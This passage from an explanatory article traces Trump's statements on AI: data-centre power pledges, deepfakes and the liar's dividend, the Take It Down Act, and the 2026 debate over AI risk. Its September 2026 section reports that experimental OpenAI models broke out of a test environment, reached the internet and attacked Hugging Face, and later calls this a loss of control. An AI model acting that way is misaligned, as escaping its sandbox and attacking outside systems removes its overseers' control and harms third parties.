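Trump said, "They're not going to be taking from the grid," but these terms imply that many of them will, because a company that makes all its own power doesn't need a separate rate from a utility. The terms let companies "provide or pay for" their power, and a July update kept that choice open by requiring them to "build, bring, or buy" it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*. The pledge is also voluntary, an objection raised in Climate Power's *Trump's Data Center "Pledge" is Another Empty Promise*.

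Fortune (2026) said it was unclear whether the pledge would protect households. Electricity prices had risen by 6.3 percent in a year, although Trump had promised to halve them, and spending on power plant construction had fallen slightly from its peak. Private plants don't fully protect households either, because a data centre with its own gas turbines buys gas in the same market as the utilities. It can therefore raise household bills even if it doesn't use the grid.

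Trump returned to the subject at the EPA on 23 July 2026, saying that more than 220 companies, utilities, state governments and others had signed the pledge. Senate Democrats' *President Trump Discusses the Ratepayer Protect Pledge at the EPA* (2026) records him saying that "nobody's ever explained to me why it's so much electricity" and that he didn't care that much. He added, "All I know is you need more than double what we produce right now."

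Training a large model keeps many thousands of chips running continuously for months, and answering users' requests takes many more. Nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, which takes more electricity to remove. Multiplying the number of chips by the power each one needs, including cooling, gives the total. By that calculation, Trump's figure was far too high.

Trump used the number in 2024 to argue that the government should expand the country's electricity supply, but by 2026 he was using it to argue against relying on the shared grid at all. He said in March that there was no way of "taking the old grid and doubling it in a matter of months or years". He was probably right, though American electricity output doubled roughly every ten years in the 1950s and 1960s, from a much lower base. But the forecast growth in demand is far less than a doubling, and utilities could supply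 a good part of it if somebody paid for the plants and lines.

In August Trump told Michael Cohen, his former lawyer, that data centres were not taking power from the grid, and that communities that turned them away were "making a mistake". Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026) corrected the first claim, reporting that some data centres are developing their own power plants but others will draw on the grid.

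## What Trump did and said about AI's dangers after the interview

On 11 August 2024, the day before he told Musk that AI needed twice the country's energy, Trump accused Kamala Harris of using AI to fake a crowd. Harris had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate, and thousands of people had come to see her at an airport near Detroit on 7 August. Trump wrote on Truth Social that "there was nobody at the plane" and that she had "A.I.'d" the photograph. He wanted her disqualified, arguing that creating a fake image is election interference.

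His evidence was that the shiny side of her plane reflected no crowd, but the crowd stood farther back, and the plane reflected the empty tarmac beside it. Photographers from several news agencies had photographed the same crowd from other angles, television crews had filmed it, and local reporters estimated it at about 15,000 people. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, ran the photograph through detection software and found no sign of AI. The other pictures were better evidence than the software, because a forger can fake one photograph but not also the live footage of competing broadcasters.

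Trump had already blamed AI for genuine footage two months before he told Maria Bartiromo how much fake footage frightened him. On 4 December 2023, two days after he promised in Iowa to cancel Biden's AI order, he said that the Lincoln Project, a group of anti-Trump Republicans, was using AI in commercials to make him look bad. The commercial in question showed him stumbling over the word "anonymous" and calling the burnt-out Californian town of Paradise "Pleasure". He had done both on camera in 2018. In March 2024 Democrats in Congress played a montage of his verbal slips at a hearing, and he said that they had used AI against him, but those clips were real too.

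### The Taylor Swift pictures

A week after the crowd claim, on 18 August, Trump posted pictures on Truth Social with the words "I accept!" One showed the singer Taylor Swift, who had not endorsed anyone, dressed as Uncle Sam and telling people to vote for Trump. Others showed young women in "Swifties for Trump" shirts. Most of the pictures were made with AI, though at least one of the women was real, and one picture was labelled satire. The same weekend, he posted an AI image of a woman resembling Harris addressing a Communist rally in Chicago, where the Democrats were about to hold their convention.

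A Fox Business reporter asked him about the Swift pictures a few days later. Trump said he knew nothing about them except that "somebody else generated them", and that AI is "always very dangerous in that way". He then repeated his earlier complaint that fakes had shown him endorsing products.

Trump had used almost the same phrase to Logan Paul about a forged announcement of a missile attack. This time he applied it to pictures he had published himself. Other people had made them, as he said, but the harm in a false endorsement comes from showing it to people who may believe it, and he had shown these to millions of followers.

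Swift endorsed Harris on 10 September. She wrote that the pictures of her fake endorsement had "conjured up my fears around AI" and had helped persuade her to be open about how she would vote. She had supported Biden in 2020 and might have endorsed Harris anyway.

### Whether it pays to call real evidence fake

Trump's claims about the crowd and the clips could give him what the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the liar's dividend. This is the advantage a public figure gains by calling genuine evidence fake once people know that convincing fakes exist. It doesn't require anyone to make a deepfake, and it grows as the public learns about them. A politician who warns people about fakes, as Trump did, therefore also makes his own denials easier to believe.

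Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran the main test of whether the trick works in *The Liar's Dividend*, which the American Political Science Review published online in 2024. In five survey experiments, they showed more than 15,000 American adults real scandals involving politicians, followed by responses the researchers had written. In some versions, the politician said the story was misinformation and that nobody could tell what was true any more. In others, he blamed his opponents and appealed to his own side. Both responses raised support for the politician, among his opponents as well as his supporters, and did better than an apology or silence. They worked when people had read about the scandal but largely failed when people had watched it on video.

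That result suggests that the Lincoln Project commercial and the congressional montage were poor targets for Trump's denials, since both were video. The Harris crowd was a still photograph, which falls somewhere in between. The experiments may not fully apply to Trump, because most Americans had made up their minds about him long before 2024, so a denial could change fewer opinions. The researchers also collected their data before anyone with a phone could make a convincing fake video, so video may be less effective against false denials now.

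Other experiments looked at the doubt that makes such denials plausible. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 people in Britain a well-known fake of Barack Obama insulting Trump. Some saw only a short deceptive cut, and others saw the full version, which reveals the trick. About a sixth of participants believed the fake, but about 36 percent of those who saw a deceptive cut were unsure what to believe, compared with 27.5 percent of those who saw the full version. The people left unsure trusted news on social media less. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found in two experiments that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve real political videos and no better at spotting deepfakes.

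Deepfakes seem to have mattered less in 2024 than many people had feared. Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes that Wired had collected from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some were satire, and in Venezuela journalists used AI newsreaders to avoid arrest. They argued that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during that year's main elections. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI had measurably changed the American result.

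These counts include only the fakes that somebody noticed. They are little help in judging how many fakes spread in private messages or whether a clip moved a few thousand votes in one place. None of them measures the liar's dividend, because dismissing real evidence as fake leaves no fake to count.

### The Take It Down Act

Back in office, Trump signed one federal law against deepfakes, the Take It Down Act, on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of an identifiable person without their consent, whether the pictures are genuine or AI-made. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish such pictures is also a crime. Websites and apps that carry users' posts must take a picture down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove copies. Trump's wife, Melania, campaigned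 for the bill, which passed the House by 409 votes to 2.

The Act covers only sexual images, a serious and common abuse of deepfakes, and does not address the abuses Trump had talked about. It would not apply to the commercial he described to Bartiromo, the New Hampshire calls that cloned Biden's voice, the Swift pictures or a false announcement of war.

Trump joked to Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill too, because nobody was treated worse online than he was. Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried that the law could be misused. The Act sets no penalty for false removal requests, and a company with 48 hours to decide may delete lawful material to be safe.

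The Act's criminal provisions took effect immediately, and in April 2026 an Ohio man became the first person convicted under it, after pleading guilty to charges that included publishing AI forgeries. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up their removal systems, so the 48-hour rule was not yet in force that January, when users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, were flooding X with sexualised pictures of real women. Since May the Federal Trade Commission has been able to seek civil penalties from companies that ignore valid removal requests.

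### The president's own fakes

Trump has posted far more AI-made material as president than he did as a candidate. In February 2025 he shared a video of Gaza as a luxury resort with a golden statue of himself, which its makers said they had meant as satire. In July he shared one of FBI agents arresting Obama in the Oval Office, and in September one of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, saying things he never said. In October he posted a video in which he wears a crown and drops brown sludge on protesters from a fighter jet. The jet video was obviously fake. The Schumer video is closer to what Trump complained about in 2024 because it used a copy of a real politician's voice, although the cartoon moustache and sombrero on the man next to him made it clear that the video wasn't real.

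He also returned to blaming AI. On 2 September 2025 reporters asked him about a video of someone throwing a bag out of an upper window of the White House. Trump said it was probably AI and that the building's windows don't open, although his officials had already told Time that the video showed a contractor doing maintenance. He then said that if something really bad happened, he might have to "just blame AI". He was joking, but he was describing the liar's dividend more plainly than politicians who benefit from it usually do, and he had just blamed AI for a real video.

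The posts continued through 2026. In September his account posted an AI picture of the actor Robert De Niro, one of his fiercest critics, in a "Trump Is My President" shirt, as Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Robert De Niro With 'Trump Is My President' Shirt* (2026) established. The picture was a false endorsement, and Trump had said somebody faked one from him. In October he posted five clips of lions and tigers attacking people, three of them AI-made, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Animal Attack Videos Posted By Trump In Truth Social Montage* (2026). He had nothing obvious to gain from posting fake clips, so he or his staff may not have noticed that they were AI-made. In November he used AI images to illustrate a story about a cabinet secretary's son recovering from a brain injury. Lead Stories' *Real AND AI-Generated Details In Trump Post About Markwayne Mullin's Son Jim* (2026) separated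 the images from the true details.

### September 2026

By then the public debate was about losing control of AI. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI models had broken out of their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store AI models and code. Two researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, then warned that AI could lead to human extinction, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026).

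On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one in July could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him that weekend. Altman wrote that competition was no excuse for recklessness, and that companies would need the government's help with international coordination.

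On Sunday, Trump told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that", but that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen". He gave no details of any rules, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). His main concern was China, and he said "whoever wins AI wins." Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also wanted to stay ahead of China but said some safety measures were necessary so that AI "doesn't run away".

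On Monday 14 September Trump dropped even the vague concession about guardrails. In one of six posts that day he wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a "HOAX". In another he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea of robots marching into cities. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". The same day he called Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and put him on speaker. Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over."

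The one real argument in his posts was to ask when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If he meant that such companies must have another motive, Philip Morris is a precedent. It supported federal regulation of tobacco in 2009, and its smaller rivals complained that the rules would protect its lead. But a company can have a selfish reason for wanting rules and still be right about the danger. The rest of his case was a comparison with climate change and the investigations into him, which he also calls hoaxes. The comparison is not evidence about AI either way.

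The claim about a strong president is harder to reconcile with the word "hoax", because a president would have nothing to stop if AI posed no danger. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports him saying that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. The government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. A president also needs to know what companies are building before he can intervene, and the requirement to report safety tests ended when Trump revoked Biden's order.

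A week later, on 21 September, Trump called the warnings a bigger hoax than Russia or climate change, but added, "We will be careful". He wrote that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to", in a post quoted at length in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). Prosecutors usually act after somebody has broken a law, so they are a weak defence against an irreversible accident. That week he received China's president, Xi Jinping, and the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump later said he hadn't wanted to do anything with China, "because we're leading".

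### The accord and what followed

On the morning of Tuesday 29 September, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. He then had lunch at the White House with the heads of tech companies. He and six executives, including Amodei, Musk and Huang, signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check them, and have a committee of their own directors review the results. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time, as Rugaber and colleagues reported for the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

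Raw Story's *Trump baffles with 'tremendous' claim after existential warning about AI* (2026) reports that he afterwards called for "tremendous self-regulation", while the Associated Press quotes him as saying approvingly that he was already "seeing tremendous self-policing". Either way, he preferred self-regulation to government rules. Asked by a reporter whether the accord was binding, he said, "I think it's morally binding, yeah." Several of the companies that signed it were already doing some of what they had agreed to.

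Trump also ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In 2024 he had laughed off a question about "super AI" with "super duper AI". When a reporter later asked who is accountable when an AI agent commits a crime like hacking, he used the new name to avoid the question, replying, "It's not AI, it's SI", according to Roll Call's transcript, *Press Gaggle* (2026). Another reporter asked what a bad actor could do with the technology, and Trump began his answer with what a good actor could do in medicine. Two years earlier, he had answered that question without being asked, giving an example that involved 13 missiles.

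The session ended as a reporter was raising Trump's "hoax" posts. *Trump Handlers Cut Event* (Wilkins, 2026) treated this as an escape. It may have been, but Trump had already been there for about half an hour.

At the start of October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI. The force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that it adopted a charter in mid-October. On 9 November Trump said that AI's risks were exaggerated and controllable, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп заявил, что риски ИИ преувеличены и их можно контролировать* (2026). This is a Russian state agency's paraphrase and deserves less weight than his own posts, but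 it is milder than "hoax" because it implies that AI does pose some risk.

On 3 December members of the task force met the companies to set dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring an auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards. The companies "will aim" to hold the first board reviews by 31 January as well. The internal controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". OpenAI's models accessed systems in this way in July, which is a form of loss of control.

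### Whether he reversed himself

Trump's "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" remark in February 2024 and his "HOAX" remark in September 2026 were about different dangers, so the second was not a reversal of the first. In 2024 he was afraid of software that imitates people, and he took no side on whether AI would take over. In 2026 he denied that it could, just after an incident that had made many people in the industry take loss of control more seriously.

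The words "all other things bad" strengthen the charge because, read literally, they include deepfakes. Trump probably didn't mean them that way, since the posts are about robots, extinction and data centres, and none of the published extracts mentions impersonation. As late as September 2025, he told the United Nations that AI could be one of the great things ever but could also be dangerous.

Trump's position on what to do about AI changed more. In February 2024 he wanted "them" to get working on the problem "right now", but in September 2026 he wrote that a strong president was all the control AI needed. The record is mixed, since he signed the Take It Down Act between those two statements and the accord two weeks after the second. His conduct has changed the most. He was alarmed to see himself endorsing a product, but his own account now shows De Niro endorsing him.

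Trump's allies see no inconsistency. David Sacks, who advises him on AI, attributes the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials, and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that September's warnings were a coordinated operation tied to the election season. Basu (2026), who reports this for Axios in *I am the Hoax Buster*, is not an ally but also thinks Trump has been an "accelerationist" from the start, meaning someone who wants AI developed as fast as possible. That view fits his promise to cancel Biden's order and his remark to Paul about being "right at the beginning of it". It fits the Bartiromo interview badly unless he thought of deepfakes as a separate nuisance that had little to do with the industry he wanted to build, which he may well have.

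Trump's critics are more concerned with who does the checking than with his consistency. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents, and expected the consequences to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Trump answers both by pointing to China. That is a reason to keep developing AI, but it doesn't bear on whether the danger is real. Amodei, who says the danger is real, signed the same accord.
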